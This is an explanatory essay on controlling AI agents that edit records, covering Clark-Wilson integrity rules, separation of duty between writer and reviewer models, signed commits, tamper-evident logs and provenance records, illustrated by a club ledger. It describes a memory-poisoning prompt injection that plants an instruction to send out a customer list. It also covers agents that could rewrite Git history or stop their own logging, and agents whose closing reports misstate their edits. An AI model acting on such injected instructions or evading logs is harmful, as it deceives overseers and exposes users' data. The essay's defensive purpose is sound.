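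The rule could also cover an agent that rewrites the whole file. The harness would hold the new version as unconstrained data and pass it to an acceptance procedure. If that procedure checked only the balance, it would again reject only Edit A. A procedure that compares the new file with the old one and allows only T3's category to change would reject Edits A, B and C, making it as strict as the narrow tool.

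This is the most natural place for an agent in Clark and Wilson's model, because rule C5 applies wherever the data came from. Applying the rule doesn't require an estimate of how often the agent makes mistakes, and the rule still holds if the agent keeps trying until something passes. However, retries can still turn Edit A into Edit B if "valid" only means "balanced".

### Why prose and code are harder

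Narrow tools suit accounting because bookkeepers do a limited number of things, such as recording a payment or reversing an entry, and somebody can write a procedure for each. This may take many procedures. Workshop participants heard that LOCK, a secure computer system built on similar structures, needed large numbers of procedures and data items even for very simple applications.

Now suppose the treasurer asks the agent to make the club's annual report clearer. No list of procedures covers all the ways to make a paragraph clearer. A tool such as replace_paragraph(number, text) would help by keeping the agent from changing other paragraphs, but the agent could still write that the club made a profit when it made a loss. To satisfy rule C2, a certifier would have to define what makes a report valid and show that every permitted change keeps it valid.

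Clark and Wilson saw a related limit in their own model, which they thought was most effective where the data describes something outside the computer. They gave weather and election forecasts as a difficult case, since nobody can check them against reality until later. Some parts of a report, such as the year's income, can be checked against reality, but its emphasis and tone can't.

Code falls between the two. Programming tools can rename a variable everywhere it occurs, which works much like a certified procedure because the program should behave as it did before. A bug fix, however, is meant to change behaviour, and the right change depends on the bug. Programmers use tests as a kind of verification procedure, but Goel and colleagues found that an agent's fix can change behaviour in ways the tests don't detect.

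### What the workshop found hard about certification

The assurance group's objections were about ordinary programs, so they apply even if a club limits its agent to narrow tools. The group thought systems of the time could already apply the enforcement rules, and its serious doubts were about the certification rules.

One doubt was that checks might not be independent of what they check. A programmer would probably write a verification procedure as a mirror image of the specification for the procedure that changes the data. Most specification errors are omissions, so the check would leave out whatever the specification left out.

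The group also worried that procedures that work alone may fail when combined, and it called combining them the riskiest step in any development project. It thought the paper had left out how to prevent procedures from interfering with one another when they run at the same time. Such interference could easily happen in a club that runs two agents on one ledger. Some duties also change with the data. For example, a cheque might need one signature below 1,000 dollars and two above. A correct assignment of duties goes out of date when the organisation changes.

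The group mainly advised working through examples, starting with one real system. Clark and Wilson accepted much of this, agreeing that "framework" might be a better word than "model" for their proposal. They also conceded that verification procedures are necessary in practice because nobody fully trusts the rest of the method. They compared this with balancing the books once a year even when the year's controls have been good.

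Certification is manageable for the club because rename_category is a few lines long and does one thing, but it gets harder with every tool the treasurer adds.

### When one model writes and another reviews

Many developers now have a second model review what the first one wrote, which the workshop's members would have called a weak form of separation of duty. They ranked having two people do the same thing as weaker than having people use different methods, and they wanted those people to have conflicting motives. Clark and Wilson also noted that the rules apply to people, while a computer can distinguish only accounts, so one person with two accounts could approve their own work. The same problem arises when an "author" agent and a "reviewer" agent run on the same model.

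Separation of duty works only if the parties don't collude. Clark and Wilson acknowledged that auditors openly make this assumption, and suggested choosing people at random so that a would-be conspirator couldn't know who their partner would be. If one model reviews another's work and the same misleading passage leads both to the same mistake, the review fails as it would if they had colluded.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens on multiple-choice questions. In a test of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. In a larger test of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies,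 so they may not be better at checking each other's work.

Errors can coincide even more in a specialised subject. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on forecasting questions, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research on different questions, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

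These studies asked models to answer questions, not to find faults in someone else's work. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, comes closer to a review. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, planted five errors in each, and then compared reviews by Claude with reviews by other models:

| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
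| Claude and Claude, in separate sessions | 42.7% |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 56.7% |

A different model did help, but it wasn't an independent check. In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their successes had been independent, the share that at least one of them found would have been about

0.373 + 0.427 − 0.373 × 0.427 ≈ 64%

or 96 errors. The pair actually found 85. Some of the gain may also be due to GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, since two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair. And the test may have been unfair to Claude. The errors were described in Korean, two-thirds of Claude's reviews in the run behind these figures were in English, and a program matched them partly by their words.

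The effect of review also depends on which model reviews which. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write and review solutions to 116 programming problems, without running the code. Claude's reviews raised the share of GPT-5.5's solutions that passed the tests from 71.6% to 89.7%. GPT-5.5's reviews fixed three of Claude's solutions but broke 13, lowering Claude's pass rate from 91.4% to 82.8%.

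The reviewers in that experiment wrote the final version themselves, so each could make changes that nobody else approved. Clark and Wilson's approach would let the reviewer only accept or reject a solution. GPT-5.5 might then have wrongly rejected some of Claude's good solutions, but it couldn't have replaced them with broken ones. A club that wants a second model to check its ledger should give that model no tool that can write.

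*The End of Code Review* (2026) goes much further in its case for AI review, arguing that coding agents can replace human reviewers. It acknowledges that models from one family may share blind spots. Its main remedy for missed defects is to have several agents, possibly running on different models, review the work and to require them to agree before approving it.

The Colombian results offer some support for this. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, so if every model had to agree, a wrong answer could get through on at most 1.6%. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Separation of duty in a business works much like requiring unanimous agreement, not a majority vote, because each person can stop a payment. The drawback of requiring every model to agree is that one mistaken model can block a right answer, so people would have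 to settle many more cases.

Another remedy is to give the reviewer something the writer didn't produce. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites research in which models wrote tests that mirrored the generating model's kinds of error. The assurance group had a similar fear about verification procedures in 1987. The paper favours reviewing against a specification that people have written. The treasurer's request is a very short specification. A reviewer who has it can spot Edit D by comparing two words, while one who sees only the finished ledger has no reason to object to "Publications".

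### Two independent sources before data gains authority

Separation of duty can also apply to information. An agent with long-term memory may save a note from a web page and act on it weeks later, after everyone has forgotten where it came from. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes an attack in which a web page contains an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever someone mentions backups. When the agent saves a summary of the page, the instruction looks like the agent's own idea.

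In Louck's design, a program outside the model labels each note by the channel it arrived through, and, as in FIDES, anything derived from an untrusted note is also untrusted. An untrusted note can determine a payment or a change of settings only if at least two independent trusted sources support the value, for example an internal register and a bank's confirmation. Ten copies of the same web page don't provide that support. Without it, the user must approve the action, and the approval is valid once, for that exact action.

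Louck tested this on eight models. When attackers disguised where their notes came from, the undefended agents carried out the harmful action in 68% of runs, and agents with the new design never did. The design still allowed every legitimate action supported by two sources. In a separate test, removing the two-source route and blocking all untrusted notes lowered the share of useful tasks completed from 96% to 77%. These results depend on the labels being correct and the sources actually being independent.

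Suppose an outside email gives A. Rossi's refund as 120. Rossi's claim form and the bank statement both show 210, so nothing supports the new figure and the agent couldn't make Edit B on its own. But, like Biba's rules, the check applies only when untrusted data has influenced the value, so it misses the agent's own copying errors.

The club could require two sources for every change to an amount, whatever caused it. This would stop Edits A and B, but every correction would require looking up documents. It wouldn't help with Edit D, because neither the bank's records nor the claim forms show which category the treasurer wanted.

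### The well-formed but wrong transaction

Edit D follows the rules when it is made through rename_category, even though nobody wanted it. An authorised user ran a certified procedure on permitted data, the procedure worked, and the ledger still balances, so the edit is a well-formed transaction.

flashdba's *Transactions Assume Intent. Agents Don’t Guarantee It*, a blog post about databases, gives a costlier example. An agent that handles supplier payments suppresses what looks like a duplicate invoice. The supplier had in fact resubmitted it for an order that was only partly fulfilled, a detail missing from what the agent had read. The database is consistent, the agent had permission, and the log shows nothing unusual.

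flashdba argues that databases could ignore this problem for fifty years because a person stood behind every change and had meant to make it. That is too generous to the past. Programs have long made payments overnight with nobody watching, and people approve wrong invoices too. Clark and Wilson included separation of duty precisely because a correct procedure can record something false. What has changed is that an agent can make hundreds of such decisions before anyone looks at one.

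Recent systems for controlling agents have the same gap. *Cordon* (2026) groups an agent's actions into transactions that take effect only if certain conditions hold, for instance that no secret data reaches an unauthorised outsider and that untrusted input hasn't caused a sensitive change. These conditions wouldn't stop Edit D. *CONTINUITY* (2026), which describes another control system, states the limit: "Integrity is not semantic correctness." If a trusted checker reaches a wrong conclusion, the system will enforce it.

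Certifying the tool further can't fix this, because the tool did what it was supposed to do. Someone has to compare the change with what the treasurer wanted, and the tool can at least make that easy. Donn Parker and Peter Neumann, who wrote the workshop's summary, suggested that when a clerk enters a customer number, the system should show the customer's full name and address to the supervisor who decides about the account. Similarly, before rename_category saves, it could show the treasurer the line "T3, printing, 120: change Printing to Publications", so that the treasurer has to check only one word instead of a whole ledger.

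## What do signatures and tamper-evident logs show about an agent's edit?

Suppose the treasurer reads that line, approves the rename and wants lasting proof of what happened. The standard security practice is to sign the new version of the ledger and enter it in a tamper-evident log, which nobody can alter later without leaving a detectable mismatch. Developers already do much of this with code that agents write, many of them using Git, which stores successive versions of files, and GitHub, a website that hosts those files.

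### From an edit to a signed commit

A saved version in Git is called a commit. Git's guide to its data model and the Git manual's page on signatures describe what goes into one. If the club kept its ledger in Git, the agent's rename would go through these steps:

1. The agent saves the new ledger to disk.
2. Git hashes the whole file and uses the hash as the ID of the stored copy.
3. Git lists the project's files with their IDs and hashes the list.
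4. Git writes a short text containing the hash of the list, the ID of the previous commit (the parent), an author, a committer, the time and a message such as "Rename T3 to Publicity".
5. A signing program computes a signature over this text with a private key, and Git inserts the signature into the text. The hash of the result is the commit's ID.
6. Git moves the branch, a label for the latest version, to the new commit.

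The signature covers the ledger only indirectly, but that is enough to detect later changes. If someone changes a digit in T4, the file's hash changes, so the hash of the list changes too and no longer matches the one in the signed text.

Git stores whole files rather than changes, and works out the difference from the parent commit when somebody asks for it. A signature on the rename therefore covers all four transactions, including the three that the treasurer never mentioned.

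### Hash chains

Because each commit contains its parent's ID, the commits form a hash chain. Write *e*<sub>*i*</sub> for the *i*-th entry, H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two pieces of data. Then

*h*<sub>*i*</sub> = H(*h*<sub>*i*−1</sub> ‖ *e*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Changing entry 3 changes *h*<sub>3</sub>, which changes *h*<sub>4</sub> and every hash after it. Anyone who wrote down *h*<sub>100</sub> can therefore detect a change to any of the first 100 entries.

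If nobody kept a hash from the original chain, the chain proves very little. An agent with a command shell could rebuild the history from entry 3 onwards, and the new chain would be as consistent as the old one. Git allows this because a branch can be moved to a different commit, and Git may eventually delete commits that no branch or other record leads to. Signatures help only if the agent can't sign the rebuilt entries.

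Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, worked on a harder version of this problem, in which an intruder may take over the machine that keeps the log. Their machine adds to each entry a message authentication code, a check value that only someone with a secret key can compute. It uses a different key each time. After writing entry *j* with key *A*<sub>*j*</sub>, it computes

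*A*<sub>*j*+1</sub> = H(*A*<sub>*j*</sub>)

and erases *A*<sub>*j*</sub>. A trusted machine elsewhere knows the first key and can recompute all the others. An intruder who arrives after entry *t* finds only *A*<sub>*t*+1</sub>. Nobody can feasibly run the hash backwards, so the intruder can't forge the earlier entries. Deleting them is still possible, but the trusted machine will notice the next time the two communicate.

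Schneier and Kelsey also note that no such scheme can stop intruders who control the machine from making it log whatever they want. The scheme is unnecessary if the machine has a constant, reliable connection to a trusted one, because the machine can send each entry there immediately after writing it.

Most agents have a connection that can carry their logs to another machine. Elastic, a software company, wrote a 280-line script that records every tool call its developers' agents make in Cursor and sends the records to a central database. The script has collected over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines. An agent that damages a laptop can't alter events already in the database if it has no write access there. But if the agent can edit the script, it might still prevent later events from being recorded.

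### Merkle trees and public logs

Hash chains are slow to check because the keeper of the log has to supply data for every later entry to prove that an old one belongs to the chain. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) presents a faster method based on Merkle trees.

A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. Let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be the hashes of four log entries. The root is

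H( H(*a* ‖ *b*) ‖ H(*c* ‖ *d*) )

To prove that the third entry is in the log, its keeper supplies *d* and H(*a* ‖ *b*). The person checking hashes the entry to get *c*, combines it with *d*, combines the result with H(*a* ‖ *b*) and compares the answer with the published root. The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree. A log of 1,048,576 (2<sup>20</sup>) entries has 20 levels, so the proof takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. With a chain, one hash per entry would take about 34 million bytes.

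For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's tree produces a 3 KB proof, compared with an 800 MB trace from a hash chain. Their prototype added 1,750 events a second on a single processor core. At that speed, adding all of Elastic's 13 million events would take about two hours, so computing time is no reason to leave an agent's actions out of such a log.

The best-known public logs of this kind record certificates, the files that browsers use to confirm that they have reached the right website. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies two kinds of proof for these logs. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. A consistency proof shows that an earlier version of the log is the beginning of the current one, so nobody has removed or changed the earlier entries. If a log grows from three entries to seven, the consistency proof has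 four hashes. For a log of 1,048,576 entries, it has at most 21. A draft IETF standard, *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), puts the inclusion proof inside the certificate.

A tamper-evident log can accept a false entry as easily as a true one. Laurie and colleagues point out that certificate logs let a website's owner discover a bad certificate, if the owner looks, but don't prevent anyone from issuing one. A dishonest log operator could also show different people different versions of the log. To counter this, Crosby and Wallach have auditors collect root hashes from many sources and demand proofs that the hashes are consistent. They insist that a log nobody audits isn't tamper-evident. They also acknowledge that a malicious user can insert garbage. Their aim was to ensure that nobody could hide or modify an entry after it had been correctly inserted.

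The club's agent isn't malicious, but if it makes Edit B, the log will preserve Edit B.

### What a valid signature asserts

A valid signature on a commit shows only that someone with access to the key signed these bytes and that the bytes haven't changed since. It doesn't prove that the key's holder approved them, and linking the key to a person takes other evidence. In the Git manual's example, the checking program prints "Good signature" and then a warning that nothing indicates the signature belongs to the named owner.

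Signatures are still worth having because Git lets users put any name on a commit, as GitHub's *Displaying verification statuses for all of your commits* explains. In June 2025, the developer blog safnet (2025) showed how easy this is to exploit by faking a commit from Copilot, GitHub's coding agent. The only visible sign of the forgery was the missing green "Verified" badge, but Copilot's genuine commits also lacked the badge because the agent couldn't sign them. The blogger had to switch off a rule requiring signatures before accepting the agent's work.

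Practice has changed since then, but not always in the same direction. devops-actions' *Claude Code Action Official* (2025) reproduces release notes from July 2025, when Anthropic's tool for running Claude on GitHub stopped signing commits by default. Without signing, the tool could use ordinary Git commands, which work better with the checks many teams run before each commit. That was a sensible trade for catching bad edits, because unlike a signature, those checks can examine the content.

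By April 2026, Copilot signed every commit. According to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026), the badge on a signed commit gives users confidence that the agent made the commit and that nobody has tampered with it. Signing also lets Copilot work in projects that require signatures, which it couldn't do before. A project that relied on the signature requirement to keep a person involved in every change now needs a different rule.

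Software suppliers use attestations, which are signed statements about how a file was produced. For example, one might record that a particular server built a program from a particular commit. The club's harness could sign an attestation that a certain session turned Monday's ledger into Tuesday's. That statement would be true whether the session made the correct rename or any of Edits A, B, C and D.

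### Why all four faulty edits carry valid signatures

GitHub's claim about tampering concerns changes made after the agent commits. The UK Ministry of Justice's developer guidance, *Signed Commits Enforcement*, states that signatures verify that commits "have not been modified after creation". The club's agent makes its mistake before the commit is created, while it is writing the new ledger. Git then hashes the faulty text, the signing program signs it, and the signature is valid because nothing has changed since.

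*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984), a classic paper on networks, explains why this kind of protection so often falls short. Its example is a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The network can guard against damage in transit by adding a checksum to every packet. But a disk may return wrong data before the file is sent, or a program may garble the data while copying it in memory. The only complete protection is for the receiving program to read the finished copy back from its disk, compute a checksum of the whole file and compare it with the original's. Since the program needs this final check anyway, the network's checks only reduce the number of retries.

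In a real case at MIT, computers called gateways joined several networks, and a checksum protected each packet between gateways. Programmers assumed that this made the transfers safe. One gateway developed a fault and swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million while copying data within its memory. The next checksum covered the swapped bytes, so the corrupted data passed the check. The fault corrupted source files of an operating system, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old printed listings.

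The agent is in the gateway's position. It receives a correct ledger, changes T4 while producing the new version, and passes the altered version to a system that protects it from then on. A longer hash or a stronger signature wouldn't help, because the mistake happens before either is applied.

In the file transfer, the final check works because the right result is known to be an exact copy. The result of a correct rename isn't a copy of any existing file, so there is no checksum to compare it with. The treasurer could get one by making the change by hand and hashing the result, but then wouldn't need the agent.

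The end-to-end argument is a guide to where to look for a check. Saltzer and colleagues mention that bank audits find withdrawals from the wrong account as well as faults deep in the database. The club can similarly check Edit B against the bank statement and Edit D against the treasurer's request.

Saltzer and colleagues also discuss delivery receipts on the ARPANET, an early network that confirmed every message it delivered. These receipts were of little help to the programs using the network because they didn't show whether the other computer had acted on the message. A "Verified" badge on the rename is of similarly little help to a treasurer who needs to know whether the rename was intended.

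### Faults in disks and processors

Hardware can also corrupt data silently, and signatures deal with some of those faults very well. What matters is whether the fault comes before or after the hash:

| How 210 becomes 120 in T4 | Does checking the signed hash reveal it? |
|---|---|
| The model writes 120 | No |
| A processor or memory fault alters the text before Git hashes it | No |
| The disk returns a wrong digit a month later | Yes |
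| The network damages the file on its way to another computer | Yes |
| A member edits the saved file after the commit | Yes |

A hash cannot detect a processor fault that occurs before the hash is computed, just as it cannot detect a model's mistake. But an ordinary program gives the same output from the same input, so engineers can check for such faults by running the program again on a second computer and comparing the hashes. Any difference means something went wrong. Saltzer and colleagues mention doing everything three times as a brute-force measure and consider it uneconomical when faults are rare.

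Running the agent twice is much less informative. Two correct versions of the ledger might differ by a blank line, which gives them different hashes. The club would do better to compare the transactions instead of the file hashes, but even if every transaction matched, both versions might be wrong.

### What signing does buy

Signed commits are much more useful after someone finds a mistake. Suppose the treasurer discovers Edit B when the bank statement arrives, a month after the rename. The cause could be the agent, the treasurer's own typing, another member or a failing disk.

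With a chain of signed commits, the treasurer can find the first version in which the refund is 120. If its signature is valid, no later disk fault or edit put the number there. If the parent commit still has 210, the change entered the ledger between those two commits. This doesn't quite prove that the agent made it, because somebody else could have altered the file on disk after the parent commit. A harness could rule out changes made before a session by checking the file against the parent commit when the session starts.

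Session logs can help investigators find out what the agent was doing. Copilot's commits name the agent as author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. They also contain a permanent link to the session's logs, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). A signature on the commit covers the link, which is in the commit message, but not the logs themselves. Somebody could delete or change the logs without affecting the signature. Adding a hash of the logs to the message would expose a change but wouldn't recover lost data.

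Some GitHub features weaken the evidence. According to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*, a commit keeps its "Verified" badge even if the owner later revokes the key. This keeps old records stable when people leave an organisation, but it also preserves the badges on any commits a thief signed before anyone noticed the theft. "Rebase and merge", a common way of merging work, creates modified commits that GitHub can't sign on the user's behalf, so the version a project adopts may be unsigned even though the agent's original was signed.

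All of this depends on a history that the agent can't rewrite. If the club's only copy of the repository is on the laptop where the agent works, a careless command could remove the version that still had 210. A second copy protects against that if it is on a server where the agent can't delete anything or move the main branch. The server doesn't need any special cryptography.

### When a hash detects the damage itself

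A hash can directly reveal an agent's mistake only when the content shouldn't have changed at all. The correct result is then an exact copy, as in the file transfer, so its hash should match the one from before the edit.

Git already works this way for whole files. If a commit changes two files in a project of 1,000, the other 998 keep their IDs. A program given the names of the two files the task concerns can compare IDs to check that the rest are unchanged, without opening them.

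The club's ledger is a single file, so its hash changes after the correct rename and after every faulty one, which tells the treasurer nothing. But the harness could hash each transaction separately before the agent starts, and again afterwards:

| Version | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As requested | Same | Same | Changed | Same |
| Edit A | Same | Same | Changed | Changed |
| Edit B | Same | Same | Changed | Changed |
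| Edit C | Same | Same | Changed | Changed |
| Edit D | Same | Same | Changed | Same |

Only T3 should change, so the harness can reject Edits A, B and C. This check requires no knowledge of bookkeeping, and it catches the wrong surname as reliably as the wrong amount. The harness accepts Edit D because T3's hash was supposed to change, and a hash doesn't show whether the new content is correct.

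The same method works for any block that people want to freeze, such as last year's signed-off accounts or the standard clauses in a contract. However, adding a space to T4 changes its hash just as changing the payee does, so an agent that tidies the layout will set off an alarm for every line it reformats. The harness can avoid this by converting each transaction to a standard form before hashing it. It must also keep the original hashes out of the agent's reach, or an agent trying to clear an error message might update the hashes along with the ledger.

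For a ledger of four transactions, comparing the old text with the new would work as well as comparing hashes. Hashes help when the old text is large or stored elsewhere. With either method, someone has to decide in advance what the task may change, which is the general problem of frame conditions.

### Who should hold the key?

If the agent runs on the treasurer's laptop under the treasurer's account, it may be able to sign with the treasurer's key. If it does, nobody can tell from the signature whether the treasurer or the agent made an edit. Giving the agent its own key solves that problem, but an agent that can read its key can also leak it, for instance by copying it into a file it publishes.

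Vendors therefore tend to keep the key away from the agent. Cursor, for example, signs every commit by its cloud agents with a key held in a hardware security module, a device that produces signatures without releasing the key. According to Cursor's *Secrets & Network*, the signatures are meant to let a team confirm that a commit came from Cursor. They identify the company's service, but people must rely on the commit message to identify the session or the user.

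The commit message can be wrong too. In *Cloud Agent co-author hook can be preempted by AI-hallucinated Co-authored-by trailer*, a user called ypark reported that Cursor's agent sometimes imitated earlier commit messages and named the wrong person as co-author. A script was supposed to add the right name, but it stopped if the message already had a co-author. Cursor confirmed the bug. A signature covers the whole message, so it would be just as valid with the wrong name. The harness should supply the information that identifies the user and the session, and the model should not be able to overwrite it.

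Similarly, GitHub marks a bot's commits as verified only if the request comes from the authenticated bot and contains no custom author or committer.

Keeping the key in the harness has another advantage that these vendors don't seem to use. The harness could sign an edit only after it passes certain checks, such as the balance check and the comparison of T4's hashes. A valid signature would then show members of the club that the edit had passed those checks, provided nothing else could use the key.

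### Signing without reading

A person could hold the key instead and sign only after reviewing the edit. Cursor's *Security overview* describes a similar process without a human signature, in which the agent's work arrives as a draft that a person must review before it merges. When a person commits through GitHub's website, GitHub signs the commit with its own key, not the person's.

If the treasurer signs personally but without reading the change, the signature is still valid, because the bytes and the key are the same as if the treasurer had read it. GitHub has a status for a related problem. According to its documentation, a commit can be marked "Partially verified" when the person who signed it isn't its author, in which case the signature doesn't guarantee the author's consent. No status shows whether the signer read the commit.

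A signature makes the treasurer responsible for an edit even if they didn't read it, and that responsibility may lead them to check edits when there is only one a week. With forty a day, they will probably sign by habit. A routine signature may even do harm if the rest of the committee sees it, assumes that the treasurer checked the refunds, and doesn't look at them.

It would make more sense for the treasurer to sign something short enough to read, such as the request itself, before the agent starts: "In T3, change Printing to Publicity, and change nothing else." The treasurer wrote this sentence and knows what it means, so the signature would be real approval. A program or another member could later compare the ledger with the signed request and find all four faulty edits, including Edit D, without relying on anyone's memory of what the treasurer wanted.

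## What must a provenance record hold to trace and repair a bad edit?

A signed request records what the treasurer wanted. If the ledger later turns out to be wrong, the treasurer also needs to know what the agent did, what it had read beforehand, and which reports have since used the result. Provenance is a record of where data came from and who did what to it.

A provenance record meets the standard in Clark and Wilson's rule C4 if somebody can reconstruct each operation from it. An ordinary program can meet this standard with a very short log entry, but an agent can't.

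### Why the record must store the agent's output

Suppose the short program rename_category changes T3. If the log holds the program's version, its inputs *x* and the old ledger *s*, anyone can run the program again and get the same new ledger:

*s*′ = *t*(*s*, *x*)

An agent's result also depends on things that vary from run to run, such as the random choices a model makes as it picks each word. Call these *r*:

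*s*′ = *a*(*s*, *x*, *r*)

The club never sees *r*, so it can't repeat the run. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds that workflows with agents also vary because they respond to data that arrives while they run. By the time anyone investigates, the vendor may have withdrawn the model. The record therefore has to store the model's outputs as well as its inputs.

For the club, a sufficient record would hold the following:

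| Contents | Use |
|---|---|
| The request, word for word, and who made it | Shows that "Publications" is wrong in Edit D |
| Each prompt as the model received it | Shows which instructions the model still had |
| The versions of the model and the harness, and their settings | Helps find other edits with the same cause |
| Every file and message the agent read | Shows whether somebody had told it that the refund was 120 |
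| Each model output and tool call, with its result | Shows whether the agent replaced a phrase or rewrote the file |
| The ledger before and after | Shows that T4 changed, and supplies the old value |
| Each approval, with what the approver saw | Shows whether the treasurer had a chance to notice the error |

The provenance record has to hold the old ledger in full. A hash of the file would show only that something had changed, which is also true after a correct rename, and it isn't a dependable way to recover the old text.

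The record should hold the exact prompts as well as the conversation, because the model may not have seen the whole conversation. When a session gets long, many harnesses replace the early part with a summary, which can leave out an instruction. Zhong and colleagues found 28 cases of this in their collection of 290 reports, and 38 in which the agent had simply ignored an instruction. If the treasurer began by telling the agent to leave refunds alone, either failure could lead to Edit B. The exact prompts show which one occurred. This affects the remedy, because switching to a better model won't help if the instruction is missing from the prompt.

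### The W3C model of provenance

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published a general vocabulary for provenance in *PROV-DM* (2013). It has three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a version of a file. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities. An "agent", in W3C's sense, is anyone or anything that bears some responsibility, including people and organisations as well as software.

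The club's rename looks like this in W3C's terms:

| Relation | In the club |
|---|---|
| used | The session used Monday's ledger and the treasurer's request |
| wasGeneratedBy | Tuesday's ledger came out of the session |
| wasDerivedFrom | Tuesday's ledger is a revision of Monday's |
| wasAssociatedWith | The AI agent carried out the session |
| actedOnBehalfOf | The AI agent acted for the treasurer |

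Under the last relation, the treasurer keeps some responsibility for the outcome. W3C also lets an activity have a plan, the steps somebody intended, and suggests comparing the plan with what happened. If the club records the request as the plan, that comparison can reveal Edit D.

W3C's vocabulary has no special terms for language models, so Souza and colleagues extended it. Their version links each use of a tool to the model calls that informed it, and each model call to its prompt, its response, and the model's name and settings. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) covers chains of agents in a similar way, with a subagent acting on behalf of the agent that coordinates it, which in turn acts on behalf of a person.

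### Backward from a wrong payee

Suppose the agent made Edit C, and two months later A. Rossi asks why the books show no refund. With a complete record, the treasurer can work backward:

1. The first stored version that names A. Russo in T4 is Tuesday's.
2. Tuesday's ledger came out of the session in which the agent renamed T3.
3. The tool call that saved it contains the text of the whole ledger, so the agent rewrote the file.
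4. Before that call, the agent had read Monday's ledger, which names A. Rossi, and a list of members, in which A. Russo comes next after A. Rossi.
5. The request doesn't mention T4, and the treasurer had approved the result after seeing only the agent's closing message.

The treasurer can now restore the name from Monday's version. The treasurer can also use the same method to distinguish between the possible causes of Edit B. If the agent had read a message from a committee member giving the refund as 120, it probably took the figure from that message. If nothing it read gave that figure for the refund, and it rewrote the whole file, it probably carried the 120 over from T3.

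These conclusions are only probable, because an agent can read something that has no effect on its edit. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used that paint while making the painting, but the painting doesn't derive from it. Likewise, the list of members might have had nothing to do with the wrong name.

The treasurer could test this by running the agent many times with the list and many times without it. But if the agent makes this mistake once in 200 runs, the chance that 20 runs show nothing is

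0.995<sup>20</sup> ≈ 90%

For a rare error, then, the treasurer may never find out why it happened. Fortunately, correcting the ledger doesn't depend on knowing why.

### Forward to every report that used the ledger

Correcting the ledger doesn't correct the documents people made from it. To find those, the treasurer follows the relations the other way, from the session to Tuesday's ledger, then to the later versions based on it, and then to every report that used any of these versions.

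Souza and colleagues designed their system partly for this. In their example, an agent running on GPT-4o would choose the settings for each layer printed by a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US. Each decision informs the next, so an early mistake could affect thousands of layers. Their evaluation was preliminary because the live connection to the printer's sensors was still under development. It shows that such a record can be used to answer questions about what led to what, but not how often it would help in practice.

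A forward trace finds documents that might be wrong, and somebody still has to check them. Suppose the club has made three documents from the altered ledger, and the list of refunds takes its amounts from the travel leg:

| Document | Edit A | Edit B | Edit C | Edit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash balance | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Spending by category | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Refunds by member | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

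A record that tracks whole files will flag all three documents whichever edit the agent made. Tracking individual fields could narrow the search, but it takes more work to maintain. Neither method will catch a balance that the treasurer read aloud at a meeting or a figure that a member copied into a private spreadsheet.

The treasurer can also search for other edits with the same cause. If a replacement tool matched text too loosely, every edit made with that version of the tool is worth checking. The main reason to record version numbers is to be able to find those edits.

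### Who should write the record?

The agent's closing message is the easiest record to keep, but the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected show that it is unreliable. Even an honest agent can't report a mistake it didn't notice, such as a miscopied refund. The agent's explanations are worth storing as part of its output, but the treasurer shouldn't treat them as evidence of what happened to the file.

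The harness is better placed to keep a provenance record because every tool call passes through it. Calls to the built-in file tools include which file the agent read and what text it wrote. Shell commands are harder to trace because the call contains the command but not necessarily its effects. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that runs a routine command to build a program with a malicious component. During the build, the component reads the user's private login key and changes the shell's settings, but a log of commands would contain only the routine build command.

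They propose moving the record down to the filesystem, the part of the operating system that stores files. Every program has to go through it to read or change a file, so it can record the actual effects of a command. But the filesystem doesn't receive the treasurer's request, and it can't link a write to the prompt that led to it. A complete record therefore combines the request, prompts and approvals from the harness with the reads and writes from the filesystem. A shared session number can connect the two.

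### Formats for marking what an agent wrote

Programmers use Git's "blame" command to find who last changed a line, but it doesn't show whether the change came from a person, an AI or both. *Agent Trace* (2026), by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, points out this gap and assesses a proposed format meant to fill it.

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) sets out that format in a draft open to comment. A trace record lists which lines in each file came from a person, an AI, a mixture of the two or an unknown source. It can also name the model, link to the conversation and include a hash of the lines so people can still identify them after they move. To investigate T4, the treasurer would use "blame" to find the commit that last changed the line, look up the record for that commit, and follow the link to the conversation.

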